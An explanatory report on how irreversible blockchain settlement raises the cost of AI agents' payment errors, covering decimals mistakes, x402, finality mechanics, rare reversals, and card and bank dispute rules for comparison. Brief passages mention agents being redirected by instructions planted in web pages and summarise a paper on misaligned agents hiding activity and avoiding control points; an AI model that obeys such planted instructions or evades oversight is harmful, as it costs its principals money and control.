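# Irreversible blockchain settlement and the cost of autonomous agent errors

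## Background: payments, settlement and agents that hold wallets

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions through tools without a person performing each step. Some agents now hold cryptocurrency wallets, which they use to buy data, computing time and other services for their *principal*, the person or firm on whose behalf they act. Once a payment from such a wallet has gone through, no bank, card network or exchange can reverse it, which makes an agent's errors more serious than they would be with card payments or bank transfers.

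People who pay by card or bank transfer also make mistakes, but banks, card networks and exchanges have procedures for correcting them. An *undo path* is any rule, power or procedure that lets someone reverse or repay a completed transaction against the recipient's will. Working out what an agent's error costs when no undo path exists requires terms from both ordinary payments and blockchains.

### The stages of a payment

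A payment has several stages. The payer first gives an instruction. In authorisation, someone with power over the payer's account checks the instruction and approves it. In clearing, the institutions on either side exchange details and work out who owes what to whom. In settlement, the money changes hands. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes much the same sequence in financial markets, where an order becomes a trade, then a cleared obligation, then a settlement and finally a record.

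When a shopper pays 60 dollars for shoes by card on a Saturday, the bank that issued the card checks that the card is valid, that the shopper has enough credit and that nothing suggests fraud. If the bank approves the payment, it places a hold on the 60 dollars, which gives the shop a period in which it can count on the money. The shopper thinks of the purchase as finished, but the bank has only promised the money at this point. The shop later "captures" the payment by claiming the final amount, and the banks often settle with each other later still, possibly several days after the purchase (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*).

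That delay gives people time to notice errors. A shop that spots a wrong price can claim a smaller amount, and a shopper can dispute the payment through the card network's chargeback process even after the banks have settled it. Settlement is therefore different from *finality*, the point after which the payment system itself will not undo a settled transfer. A card payment can remain open to dispute long after it settles, whereas a blockchain payment becomes final soon after settlement, by a process that varies between networks.

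### Ledgers, keys and tokens

A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. They follow fixed rules to agree on each new batch of entries, which they add without rewriting old ones. Each account on the ledger has an *address*, a long string of characters. An ordinary address has a matching *private key*, a secret number used to create digital signatures. A *wallet* is the software or device that stores keys and signs with them.

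The network moves funds out of an ordinary address whenever it receives a transaction with a valid signature, whoever or whatever produced that signature. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, calls this kind of authority a bearer asset, which, like cash, can be used by whoever holds it. An operator can narrow or withdraw the credentials that software normally uses to reach an online service, but anyone who has the private key can spend the funds.

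A *token* is a unit of value that a ledger records. It is unrelated to the tokens in which language models process text, although an agent may use both kinds during one task, and Gong warns that confusing them blurs the cost of computing with the transfer of money. A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that runs when a transaction calls it. Most tokens are simple smart contracts that keep a table of who owns how much and update it when a properly signed transfer arrives. A *stablecoin* is a token whose issuer tries to keep it worth one unit of an ordinary currency, in most cases the dollar, usually by holding reserves. Circle's USDC is the stablecoin that comes up most often in agent payments.

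### How an agent signs a payment

Suppose a firm's agent needs a market-data file that costs 0.25 USDC. To pay for it, the agent's language model writes a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a transfer tool and gives the recipient, token and amount. The software around the model then carries out the call, because the model cannot move money itself. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, divides the work between model and software in the same way.

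Wallet software turns that call into a transaction. It finds the address of the token's smart contract, puts the amount into the format the contract expects, and adds a network fee and a serial number. The wallet then signs the transaction with the private key. Because the signature covers the exact recipient and amount, changing either would invalidate it. The network's computers check the signature, check that the sending address holds enough, and run the token contract, which lowers the sender's balance and raises the recipient's. The model receives a receipt as text, and the agent continues its task.

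None of these checks tests whether the payment makes sense. A valid signature proves that someone or something with access to the key approved these figures, but not why. The serial number prevents the network from executing one signed transaction twice, but an agent that never saw its receipt can still sign a second payment for the same file. Algithami compares a blockchain transaction with a request to a weather service. If a bad request returns the wrong forecast, the agent can ask again, whereas a bad transaction can be a permanent loss. Language models are an awkward match for blockchains because they may give different outputs from the same input, while a blockchain executes a given valid instruction the same way every time.

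Agents differ in how much of this sequence they control. Algithami classifies them by whether they only read the ledger, simulate or draft transactions, act under delegated permissions, or sign on their own. When an agent drafts a transfer for a person to sign, that person can catch an error before any money moves, but an agent that signs on its own has no such check unless someone adds one.

Amounts are especially easy to get wrong because token contracts on Ethereum and similar networks store only whole numbers. To allow small payments, a contract divides each token into many tiny units and stores balances as counts of those units. The token's *decimals* setting is the number of places to shift the decimal point to convert tokens to units. USDC has six decimals, so one USDC is 1,000,000 units and the 0.25 USDC file costs 250,000 units. Many other tokens have eighteen decimals, and 250,000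 units of one of those would be a quarter of a trillionth of a token.

Now suppose that the transfer tool expects an amount in whole tokens and converts it to units itself, but the model passes the price in units, 250,000. The tool builds a transfer of 250,000 USDC, a million times the price. If the wallet holds 500 USDC, the transfer fails for lack of funds and costs at most a fee. If the wallet holds the firm's treasury, the transfer goes through. An error of two decimal places, which turns 25 cents into 25 dollars, goes through from either wallet.

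In practice, payment requests can contain raw numbers. One that Wang and colleagues reproduce gives the seller's price as 1000, next to a field for the address of the token's contract. Reading this as a tenth of a cent requires knowing that the token is USDC and that USDC has six decimals.

### Four kinds of bad payment

A wallet can lose money in four ways that look alike on the ledger. The first is the agent's own error, where the payment sent differs from the one the agent intended. Examples include the 250,000 USDC transfer, a payment to a mistyped address, and a second payment for a file the agent had already bought.

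In an *authorised error*, the agent had permission to make the payment but its principal did not want it. The agent might buy last year's file instead of this year's, or it might take "get whatever data you need" as permission to buy four thousand files. Every technical step works. The two categories overlap, since a mistake in the amount may still fall within the agent's spending permission, and it is often hard to tell afterwards which occurred. In both, nobody was trying to cheat, and the recipient may be an ordinary seller or a stranger who did nothing.

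The third way is deception. Someone plants an instruction in a web page that the agent reads, or offers a service that does not exist, and the agent signs a payment it would not otherwise have signed. The fourth is key theft, in which the thief signs the payment and the agent may play no part. Better key storage helps prevent theft but not errors such as a misplaced decimal point.

Writers on the subject often treat an agent's errors and attacks on the agent as one problem. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, which reports research the company commissioned, asks who should be responsible if an agent "buys the wrong thing, or a malicious prompt redirects its spending". Zhang and colleagues describe one of the main problems with agent payments as "misuse under valid authorization". This phrase is closer to the difficulty, because permission and a valid signature do not show that the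 principal wanted the payment. This report covers the agent's own errors and authorised errors. Theft and deception raise the question of how to keep an adversary out, and they have a large literature of their own.

### x402, and the choice of a blockchain

The most widely used system for agent payments on blockchains is x402, a protocol that makes payment part of a web request. It is named after status code 402, "Payment Required", which web engineers reserved in 1997 for a kind of online payment that never became common. When software requests a paid resource, the server returns code 402 with the price, the token to pay in and the recipient. The buyer's wallet signs an authorisation for that amount, and the software repeats the request with the authorisation attached. A third-party service called a *facilitator* checks the authorisation for the seller, later submits the transfer to the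 blockchain and pays the network fee.

Wang and colleagues liken the facilitator's check to a card authorisation and the later transfer to a capture. Unlike with a card payment, no bank stands behind the buyer's promise, and the settled payment is effectively irreversible, with no dispute process. The interval between the two steps is also short, and in their example the signed authorisation is valid for 106 seconds. In their account, the server does its work before it triggers settlement, which protects the buyer from paying for a request that fails, but not from paying when the agent asked for the wrong thing.

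Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, developed x402. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in July that control of the protocol had passed to a new x402 Foundation, whose 40 members include Visa, Mastercard and American Express.

Payment totals do not show how much agents use x402, because ordinary scripts can use it too and their payments look the same on the ledger. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-analytics firm TRM Labs, counted about 198.9 million x402 settlements worth 52.7 million dollars on three networks between May 2025 and September 2026, or roughly 26 cents each. USDC made up 99.6 per cent of the value. After removing addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, Hodge had 25.62 million dollars left. Between 0.6 and 7.5 per cent of that, or about 150,000 to 1.9 million dollars,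 looked like payments by agents. Hodge concedes that this estimate may be too low, because the tests classify an agent as a script if it repeatedly pays one service the same price.

An academic study gives similar grounds for caution. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced 136.7 million x402 settlements over 280 days to June 2026 on Base, the network where most of this activity takes place. About 85 per cent were self-payments or stayed within a group of linked wallets. Facilitators cover the network fees, so an operator can run up a huge count at almost no cost to itself. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing the entire total would cost about 355,583 dollars in fees.

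The analytics company Chainalysis found that more than 87 per cent of over 138 million x402 payments on Base were worth between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents, according to wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*. An agent that buys the wrong web page through x402 today therefore usually wastes a few cents. But the loss can be much larger if the agent gets the amount wrong, because an agent that signs with an unrestricted key can send the wallet's whole balance.

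Automating payments does not require accepting that exposure. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists among common misconceptions the idea that a crypto wallet makes an agent autonomous. Its view carries some weight because many of the contributors work at a research initiative devoted to cryptocurrencies and smart contracts. A wallet lets software pay without a person approving each transaction, but the survey notes that agents can and already do use centralised financial systems in the same automated way. Mastercard's Agent Pay, for instance, lets agents pay with card credentials under limits that the user delegates, and the x402 Foundation intends its protocol to cover cards as well as stablecoins.

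Among the reasons to choose a blockchain anyway, Allen and colleagues mention neutrality and resistance to censorship, meaning that the network treats a payment from software like any other and one company cannot easily block it. For small purchases, cost is the more practical reason. A fixed card fee can be many times the price of a one-cent request, and Zhang and colleagues add that card systems authorise each interaction separately, which makes them poorly suited to long runs of small payments. These arguments are much weaker for a 900-dollar flight. Visa, which has an obvious interest in the answer, thinks cards fit purchases of that sort and stablecoins fit payments between machines. That division makes sense for handling mistakes, because if an agent books the wrong flight with a card, its principal can dispute the charge, whereas with a stablecoin the principal has to ask the airline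 for a refund.

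## How an on-chain transfer becomes final, and who can still undo it

A principal can dispute a card charge because a bank or card network can return the money. Whether anyone can do the same for a blockchain payment depends on how the network makes transfers final, who issued the token and who holds the keys.

After a wallet signs a transfer, it sends the transfer to the network's computers, which pass it around until one of them includes it in a *block*, a batch of transactions added to the ledger together. Until then, the payer's only way to cancel the transfer on Bitcoin or Ethereum is to sign a conflicting transaction with a higher fee and hope it enters a block first. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so an agent would have to notice its mistake almost at once. After the original transfer enters a block, the payer can no longer withdraw it.

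The transfer is not final at that point, because the computers may disagree for a while about which blocks belong on the ledger. Bitcoin resolves such disagreements by computing power, and Ethereum and Solana by voting.

### Bitcoin: reversal grows less likely with each block

*Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper by the pseudonymous Nakamoto, proposed a network that would let people make irreversible payments to each other online without a financial institution in between. Nakamoto argued that banks cannot offer completely non-reversible payments because they cannot avoid mediating disputes, and that the cost of mediation limits how small a practical payment can be. Much the same reasoning about small payments now draws agent operators to x402.

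In place of a bank, Bitcoin uses *proof of work*. Computers called miners compete to solve a numerical puzzle that takes a lot of computing, and the winner adds the next block, about every ten minutes on average. Each block contains a fingerprint of the block before it, so anyone who alters an old block must redo the work for that block and every later one. The other computers accept whichever valid chain of blocks has the most work behind it.

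Under that rule, a payer with a lot of computing power could send bitcoin to a shop, collect the goods, and meanwhile mine a private version of the ledger in which the same coins go back to the payer. If the private version overtook the public one, the payer could publish it, the other computers would switch to it, and the payment to the shop would disappear from the ledger. Shops therefore wait for several more blocks before they hand over valuable goods, and Nakamoto calculated how much safety each block adds.

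Let q be the attacker's share of the network's computing power, and p = 1 − q the share that honest miners hold. Each new block goes to the attacker with probability q and to the honest miners with probability p, so the gap between the two chains widens or narrows by one block at a time. If q is smaller than p, an attacker who is n blocks behind has this chance of ever drawing level:

(q/p)^n

With 10 per cent of the computing power, q/p is one ninth, so each extra block of lag makes success nine times less likely. The full calculation must also allow for the blocks that the attacker mined in secret while the shop was waiting. If the shop waits for z blocks, the attacker will on average have found λ = z × q/p of them. Nakamoto assumes that the actual number, k, follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting random events that occur at a steady rate, and combines the chance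 of each k with the chance of closing the gap that remains:

P = 1 − Σ (λ^k e^(−λ) / k!) × (1 − (q/p)^(z−k)), summed over k from 0 to z

For an attacker with 10 per cent of the computing power and a shop that waits for six blocks, λ is two thirds and P is 0.0002428, or about 0.02 per cent. In the paper's results, which BSV Blockchain reprints with the program that produced them, the same attacker succeeds about 20 per cent of the time if the shop waits for one block and about 0.09 per cent if it waits for five. An attacker with 30 per cent of the computing power still succeeds nearly 18 per cent of the time after five blocks, and about 4 per cent even after ten.

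Nakamoto's formula slightly underestimates the risk because it assumes that the honest miners find their z blocks in exactly the average time. Allowing for luck on both sides raises the six-block figure to about 0.06 per cent. Either way, the probability of a reversal never reaches zero, so Bitcoin has no single moment at which a payment becomes final. Engineers call this *probabilistic finality*. Recipients choose how much risk to accept, and waiting for six blocks, about an hour, became a common choice.

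An honest payer cannot use this remaining uncertainty to undo a mistaken payment. The network's computers reject invalid transactions whoever mines them, so even a successful attacker can take back only money they recently spent. A firm whose agent overpaid would meet that condition, but it would have to mine blocks faster than the rest of the network to recover its coins. Even with a tenth of all Bitcoin mining power, it would fail more than 99.9 per cent of the time once six blocks had passed.

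### Ethereum and Solana: validators vote

Ethereum replaced proof of work in 2022 with a system of *validators*, computers whose operators have locked up some of the network's currency, ether, as a deposit called a *stake*. Validators vote on which blocks belong on the ledger, with votes weighted by stake. A block is final once validators with at least two thirds of the total stake have voted for it in two successive rounds.

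The process is slow because each round has so many votes, well over 600,000 according to Edgington, who coordinates work on faster finality at the Ethereum Foundation. Each round lasts 32 slots of 12 seconds, so two rounds take 2 × 32 × 12 = 768 seconds. A transaction usually enters the ledger partway through a round, which adds half a round on average, for an expected time of 960 seconds, or 16 minutes. The Ethereum Foundation's *Fast Confirmation Rule* gives a normal range of 13 to 19 minutes.

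The two-thirds requirement also makes it expensive to finalise two contradictory versions of the ledger. Each version would need the votes of two thirds of the stake. Any two groups of that size share at least a third of the stake, so validators holding that much would have signed both versions. Their signatures would prove it, and the protocol would destroy their deposits, a penalty Edgington puts at almost 13 million ether. Contradictory versions cannot both become final if less than a third of the stake is hostile.

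Before a block is final, a network fault or an attack can remove it from the ledger, which is called a *reorganisation*. Companies that receive payments decide how much of that risk to take. Circle's standard route for moving USDC between blockchains waits for Ethereum's finality, which takes about 15 minutes. Its fast route waits for two blocks, about 20 seconds, but Circle charges a fee for it and limits the total amount in transit. A newer method, the fast confirmation rule, can indicate after about 13 seconds that a block will stay on the ledger, but it assumes that messages between validators arrive on time and isn't backed by a penalty that destroys validators' deposits.

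Base, the network that carries most x402 payments, processes transactions itself and then records them on Ethereum. Sellers on Base treat a payment as complete within seconds, but it gets Ethereum's full guarantee only after Ethereum finalises the record.

Faster voting on Ethereum is not coming soon. Its next upgrade, Glamsterdam, was running on test networks in late November 2026 and had no date for the main network, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026). Glamsterdam's two main features change how computers build and process blocks but keep the two rounds of voting. Edgington wants to separate finality votes from the votes that choose each new block, possibly in 2027, and eventually cut the wait for finality to about ten seconds.

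On 21 October 2026 Solana's validators replaced the voting system that the network had used since 2020. Under the old system, a transaction became final after votes had accumulated over 32 blocks' worth of time, about 12.8 seconds. Validators now send votes directly to each other, and the Solana Foundation's *Alpenglow* (2026) gives a target of roughly 150 milliseconds for finality. Crypto Valley Journal's *Solana Alpenglow upgrade to cut finality to 150 milliseconds* explains that a block is final after one round of voting if validators with at least 80 per cent of the stake approve it, and after two rounds if the first draws between 60 and 80 per cent. That article, published just before the launch, cautioned that the speed had yet to be shown on the main network. The Block's *Anza's Alpenglow goes live on Solana, cutting finality to 150 milliseconds* (2026) repeats the figure after the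 launch, but the figure comes from Anza, the company that built the system.

The difference between 16 minutes and 150 milliseconds matters a great deal to a shop or an exchange waiting to rely on a deposit, but much less to someone who has sent the wrong amount. Before finality, the network might fail to keep a payment, but the payer has no right to cancel it. Even a reorganisation seldom helps. Edgington notes that transactions from a discarded block usually return to the queue and enter a later one, so a mistaken payment will probably be included again.

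### What validators and miners do not check

When validators vote for a block, they confirm that every signature in it matches its account, every sender has enough money, and every smart contract ran correctly. If an agent sends 250,000 USDC for a file that costs 25 cents, the transfer still meets these conditions, and a validator that rejected it would be breaking the protocol.

Identifying a payment as a mistake requires comparing what happened with what the principal wanted, and the ledger records only what happened. A smart contract can enforce a spending limit, but Gong points out that it cannot check whether an agent stayed within its institution's mandate or whether a malicious web page manipulated the agent. The network therefore cannot identify mistaken payments, and more computing power or voting would not change that.

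Algithami writes that blockchain transactions have no "undo button", since nobody can roll back a finalised transaction without violating the assumptions that let the computers agree. This is correct about the ledger's history, but it leaves open whether someone can reach the money another way.

### Marino and Juels's argument

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (Marino and Juels, 2025), a position paper, presents the fullest case that blockchains make agents more dangerous. It bases this case on two properties of blockchains, *sovereignty* and *immutability*. People generally hold and move ordinary money through financial institutions, and banks or the governments that oversee them can monitor a payment, halt it or freeze an account. Sovereignty means that blockchains, by design, have no such control point. Immutability means that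 nobody can erase or modify a transaction once the network's computers have accepted it.

They conclude that when an agent's error sends funds to a wrong address, "no entity has the power to undo it", whereas banks and card companies often can. They apply this equally to error, to misuse by a person and to *misalignment*, where an agent pursues goals that its developers did not intend. They see a longer-lasting problem with smart contracts, because a faulty contract published by an agent may stay on the ledger and keep harming people long after someone has switched off the agent.

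On-chain transfers are hard to reverse mainly because of sovereignty, meaning who controls the funds, and less because of immutability. Banks can reverse a payment without erasing anything, by adding a second entry that moves the money back. A blockchain can record such an entry just as easily, but normally nobody can make it without the recipient's signature.

Honest errors also differ from the cases that worry Marino and Juels most, in which agents hide their activity or learn to avoid control points. An agent that has overpaid for a file isn't hiding anything, and its principal would gladly cooperate with anyone able to help. Pseudonymity is still a problem, but only because the principal may not know who owns the address that received the money.

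Marino and Juels concede that the two properties have gaps. They mention the controls in stablecoin contracts, the "escape hatches" in some smart contracts, and at least one rollback on Ethereum. Exchanges and services that hold customers' keys can also intervene. They say these gaps would make the harms milder, and several of the defences they propose depend on them. How much milder an honest error becomes depends on who has used these powers, for whom and how quickly.

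### When a whole network intervenes

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum and held roughly a seventh of all ether. On 17 June 2016, an attacker used a flaw in the contract to withdraw about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than 50 million dollars. The contract's rules prevented the attacker from moving the stolen ether for about four weeks, which gave Ethereum's developers time to respond.

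Ethereum's developers wrote a new version of the network's software with a one-off instruction to move the fund's ether into a contract from which investors could withdraw their share. Most operators installed it, and the instruction took effect on 20 July, 33 days after the theft. Changing the rules in a way that older software rejects is called a *hard fork*. Some operators objected that a majority should not be able to rewrite balances and kept running the old software. Their network survives as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the coins.

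Marino and Juels call this kind of event a rollback, while Edgington says that Ethereum's community has never intervened to rewrite the chain's history. The two accounts are compatible. The blocks that recorded the theft are still on Ethereum's ledger, and the fork changed who owned the ether only from one block onwards, much as a bank corrects an account with a new entry.

A later episode is closer to an ordinary error. In November 2017 a user accidentally destroyed shared code that several hundred Ethereum wallets depended on, which made more than 500,000 ether impossible to move. Parity Technologies, which had written the code, supported a fork to restore access. Nobody else had received the ether, so returning it to its owners would not have taken money directly from anyone. Ether holders still voted against the proposal in April 2018, and the developers never adopted it. Many opponents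 feared that a second rescue would make such rescues routine.

Intervention can be much quicker on a network with fewer validators. Sui had a little over a hundred on 22 May 2025, when an attacker exploited a flaw in Cetus, the network's largest exchange, and took about $223 million. The attacker moved roughly $60 million of it to Ethereum, where Sui's validators could not freeze it. Within hours, Sui's validators began ignoring transactions from the two addresses that held most of the rest, which froze about $162 million.

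Freezing the money did not return it, because the attacker still held the keys. Validators therefore voted on an upgrade that would let the network move the frozen funds without the attacker's signature. By 29 May validators and stakers with about 90 per cent of the stake had approved it. The frozen money went back towards Cetus's customers, a *restoration* of the earlier state. A loan from the Sui Foundation helped to cover the money that had left the network. This was *compensation*, money paid to make up for a loss that has not been reversed.

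Both rescues followed thefts large enough to threaten the network's reputation or a good part of its economy. Operators had a strong reason of their own to coordinate, and there were thousands of victims. The Sui rescue shows that a week can be enough, but about a hundred organisations have to agree. They will not do that for a firm that has lost 250,000 dollars through a misplaced decimal point, let alone for one that has lost 25 dollars.

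### When a token's issuer intervenes

A stablecoin's issuer can intervene on its own. Circle can put an address on a blocklist, and the USDC contract then blocks transfers to or from it. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, USDT, can also destroy the tokens at a frozen address and issue replacements elsewhere. These steps need only a transaction from the issuer, so they can take effect within minutes of a decision.

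Since USDC makes up almost all x402 payments by value, this power is the most relevant to agents. Circle could in principle use it to correct many of their errors, but uses it mainly to comply with the law, for instance when a court or a sanctions authority orders a freeze. Under its terms, USDC transfers are not reversible, and the losses that senders accept expressly include those from accidental transfers. Freezing tokens would not be enough to reverse a payment. Circle would also have to take them from a recipient who may have earned them honestly and has no opportunity to reply.

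Tether has sometimes helped users who made honest mistakes. In 2020 it restored about a million dollars in USDT to a trader who had sent the money to a smart contract that could not release it. Tether did this by choice, and the decision was easy because no recipient stood to lose money.

An issuer can correct its own errors far more freely. On 15 October 2025, Paxos accidentally created $300 trillion of PYUSD, the dollar stablecoin it issues for PayPal. It destroyed the excess within about half an hour. The company blamed an internal technical error and said customers' money was safe.

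Paxos recovered quickly from this enormous error without reversing a payment to anyone. The new tokens had gone to an address it controlled, so it could destroy them without anyone else's agreement. If it had sent even a small part of them to strangers, it would have needed to freeze their addresses, and some of the tokens might already have been traded on an exchange.

### When the payment never reached the blockchain

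A cryptocurrency exchange often holds its customers' coins in its own wallets, so the customers do not hold the keys. It keeps a private record of how much each customer has, as a bank does. When one customer pays another inside the exchange, only that record changes, and the exchange can change it back.

Bithumb, a South Korean exchange, relied on this in February 2026. It had meant to give customers small cash prizes, typically 2,000 won (less than two dollars), but someone entered the prizes in bitcoin instead of won. Bithumb credited customers with about 620,000 bitcoin, worth more than 40 billion dollars and many times what it held. By Bithumb's account, it blocked trading and withdrawals on the affected accounts within 35 minutes and recovered 99.7 per cent of the credits. Customers had already sold most of the remainder, close to 1,800 bitcoin, and Bithumb covered the shortfall with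 its own assets.

Like an agent that confuses tokens with units, Bithumb got the number right and the unit wrong. It could correct the mistake because the customers' bitcoin existed only as entries in its own database. If a customer had withdrawn real bitcoin to a private wallet, Bithumb would have had to ask for it back or sue. An agent whose wallet is held by an exchange has the same protection when it pays another customer of that exchange, if the exchange is willing to help. An x402 payment on Base has no such protection because the transfer takes place on the public ledger.

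### When the recipient sends the money back

Anyone who receives a mistaken payment can return it with a new transfer. Paxos could erase 300 trillion dollars of its own token, but when it made a mistake in bitcoin, it had to rely on the recipient to return the money. In September 2023 it paid a network fee of almost 20 bitcoin, about 500,000 dollars, to send roughly 2,000 dollars. The fee went to F2Pool, the group of miners that had added the block containing the transfer. Paxos asked for the money, and F2Pool returned it within a week, although one of its founders complained publicly about agreeing to do so.

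It helped Paxos that F2Pool was an established business anyone could contact, that the payment was an obvious error, and that a refusal would have been public. A stranger who receives an unexpected sum at an anonymous address faces much less pressure to return it. The recipient may also have spent the money, or may be a smart contract with no function for returning it. In the worst case, nobody holds the key to the address, so nobody can return the money.

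Sellers that accept x402 payments fall somewhere between F2Pool and the anonymous stranger in how likely they are to return a mistaken payment. A principal can usually find the website that sold the file, and a seller that wants repeat business may refund a payment of a hundred times its listed price. It is harder to argue for a refund after an authorised error. If an agent bought last year's file at the correct price, the seller delivered what the agent ordered and has no obvious reason to return the money.

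### What "irreversible" means for an ordinary user

Suppose an agent pays 25 dollars in USDC for a file priced at 25 cents, and its principal notices the next morning. By then the payment is final. Validators have no procedure for hearing complaints, and Circle's terms leave the loss with the sender. The principal can ask the seller to refund the difference. If the seller ignores the request, the principal could sue, but a lawyer would cost more than the claim is worth.

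The outcome would hardly change if the agent had sent 250,000 dollars to a stranger's address. The principal would have more reason to hire a lawyer and investigators, but would still need to find out who controls the address before that person moved the money. Some designers have proposed tokens with a built-in reversal period, but the USDC that agents use today has none.

On-chain payments are therefore irreversible in a narrower sense than Marino and Juels's sentence about "no entity" suggests. Some entity often has the power to undo a transfer, and several have used it, mostly against large thefts or to correct their own mistakes. But an ordinary user who makes an ordinary error has no right to a reversal and no procedure for requesting one. A principal who gives an agent a wallet may get money back through someone's goodwill, but cannot count on it when deciding how much the agent may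 spend.

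## How card and bank payments are reversed

Banks and card networks do not reverse every mistaken payment either. Each type of payment has its own rules for who can start a reversal, on what grounds and by when, and someone pays for every reversal. These rules can matter more than the fees when a firm decides whether its agent should pay by card, bank transfer or stablecoin.

### Card payments

In a card purchase, the cardholder's bank is the *issuer* and the merchant's bank is the *acquirer*. When a shopper disputes a 60-dollar charge for shoes that never arrived, the issuer credits the shopper and claims the money from the acquirer through the card network. The acquirer then takes the money from the merchant's account and usually charges the merchant a fee. This is called a *chargeback*. The merchant can contest it with evidence such as a delivery record. If neither side concedes, the network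 decides the case and charges the loser a fee, which can be several hundred dollars.

In the United States, federal law sets consumers' minimum rights to dispute a payment. Regulation Z lets a consumer with a credit card dispute a "billing error" by writing to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* counts as billing errors unauthorized charges, goods that the consumer did not accept or the merchant did not deliver as agreed, and the issuer's accounting mistakes. The issuer must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles or 90 days, whichever is shorter, and the consumer can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime. A consumer who accepted the goods cannot use this procedure to dispute their quality.

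Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a consumer can still take a quality complaint to the issuer, but must first try to resolve it with the merchant. The purchase must also have cost more than 50 dollars and taken place in the consumer's home state or within 100 miles of home, conditions poorly suited to online shopping. The same section limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to 50 dollars, and the U.S. Code requires an issuer seeking to collect even that amount to prove that the conditions for liability are met.

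Visa and Mastercard add their own rules, which usually allow 120 days for a dispute and cover debit cards as well as credit cards. The rules also protect cardholders from liability for the first 50 dollars of most unauthorised charges. Grounds for a dispute include a merchant charging twice for one sale or charging a different amount than the cardholder agreed to.

All these grounds concern something a merchant, a bank or a thief did. A shopper who accidentally orders two pairs of shoes has no billing error, because the shop delivered two pairs as agreed, and has to rely on the shop's returns policy. The same is true of a principal whose agent books the wrong flight by card, since the airline has a good defense against any dispute if it sold the ticket the agent requested.

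A successful chargeback moves the loss to someone else. A shop that sent the shoes to a thief loses both the shoes and the 60 dollars. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier*, a law firm's guide to agent purchases, explains that the issuer generally repays the cardholder first, then passes the loss through the acquirer to the merchant, unless the merchant can prove that the cardholder authorised and authenticated the payment. The issuer sometimes bears the loss itself, for instance when it approved a fraudulent online payment after an extra identity check. If the merchant has gone bankrupt, the acquirer bears the loss.

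Mastercard estimated in 2025 that there would be about 261 million chargebacks worldwide that year, worth about 34 billion dollars, or roughly 130 dollars each, and that the number would reach 324 million a year by 2028. It put a bank's own cost of handling one at about 9 to 10 dollars. Mastercard sells services that help merchants avoid disputes, so it has a reason to emphasise the problem, but even a much lower handling cost would rule out chargebacks for the purchases that agents make through x402, such as a 25-cent file.

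Firms also have fewer rights than consumers. The procedures for billing errors and complaints against merchants apply to consumer credit. The 50-dollar limit does cover business cards, but an issuer that supplies ten or more cards for a firm's employees can agree on different terms with the firm.

### Debits and transfers from a bank account

Regulation E covers electronic transfers to and from consumers' bank accounts, including debit-card purchases. The consumer has 60 days from the relevant statement to report an error, and can start by telephone. The bank normally has 10 business days to investigate, according to *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025), a Federal Reserve guide for banks. It can take 45 days, or 90 in some cases (including debit-card purchases), if it credits the consumer's account in the meantime. If the consumer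 says a transfer was unauthorised, the bank has to prove otherwise or bear most of the loss.

Regulation E covers errors that include an "incorrect" transfer. Banks generally take this to mean one that differs from the customer's instruction, such as a payment of 500 dollars when the customer entered 50. If the customer entered 500 by mistake, the bank followed the instruction, and the customer has no right to a correction.

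A payer's own mistake is easier to reverse on the automated clearing house (ACH), the network that US banks use to process payroll, bills and many business payments in batches. If a firm's payroll software pays an employee twice, the firm can send a reversal, a new entry that takes the second payment back out of the employee's account. Nacha, which governs the network, allows this if the original payment was a duplicate, went to the wrong recipient or was for the wrong amount. The reversal must reach the recipient's bank within five banking days of settlement. The recipient doesn't have to agree. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, reversing a mistaken direct deposit on one of these grounds is not an unauthorised transfer, so the employee cannot use Regulation E to get the money back.

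ACH reversal suits an agent's errors better than most other ways of undoing a payment. If an agent sent 250,000 dollars by ACH for a file costing 25 cents, its principal would have about a week to reverse the payment and would have to prove only that the amount was wrong. But if the recipient has emptied the account, the recipient's bank returns the reversal unpaid, and the principal has to ask the recipient for the money or sue.

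### Wires and instant payments

Businesses in the United States often make large payments by wire, which moves a single sum from one bank to another. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z* lists wires among the exceptions to Regulation E. Wires fall instead under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted.

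Under Article 4A, a sender can cancel a wire only if the notice arrives before the bank has acted on the instruction. On Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's wire system, the payment is final once the Federal Reserve credits the recipient's bank, which often happens within minutes. After that, the sender's bank can request a recall, but the recipient's bank can refuse, and it can agree only if the wire was unauthorised or the sender paid twice, paid the wrong person or paid too much. The sender must cover the recipient's bank's costs, including legal fees, even if the attempt fails. Banks are reluctant to take money out of a customer's account at a stranger's request, so they normally ask the customer for permission first.

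Typing mistakes are especially dangerous in wire transfers because the recipient's bank can pay by account number alone, even if the name on the wire belongs to someone else, as long as it does not know about the mismatch. The loss then usually falls on the sender, who must recover the money from whoever received it. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, adds that if a company and its bank agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure for payment orders, and the bank follows it in good faith, an order generally binds the company even if nobody there authorised it. An agent with the company's banking credentials can pass such a procedure.

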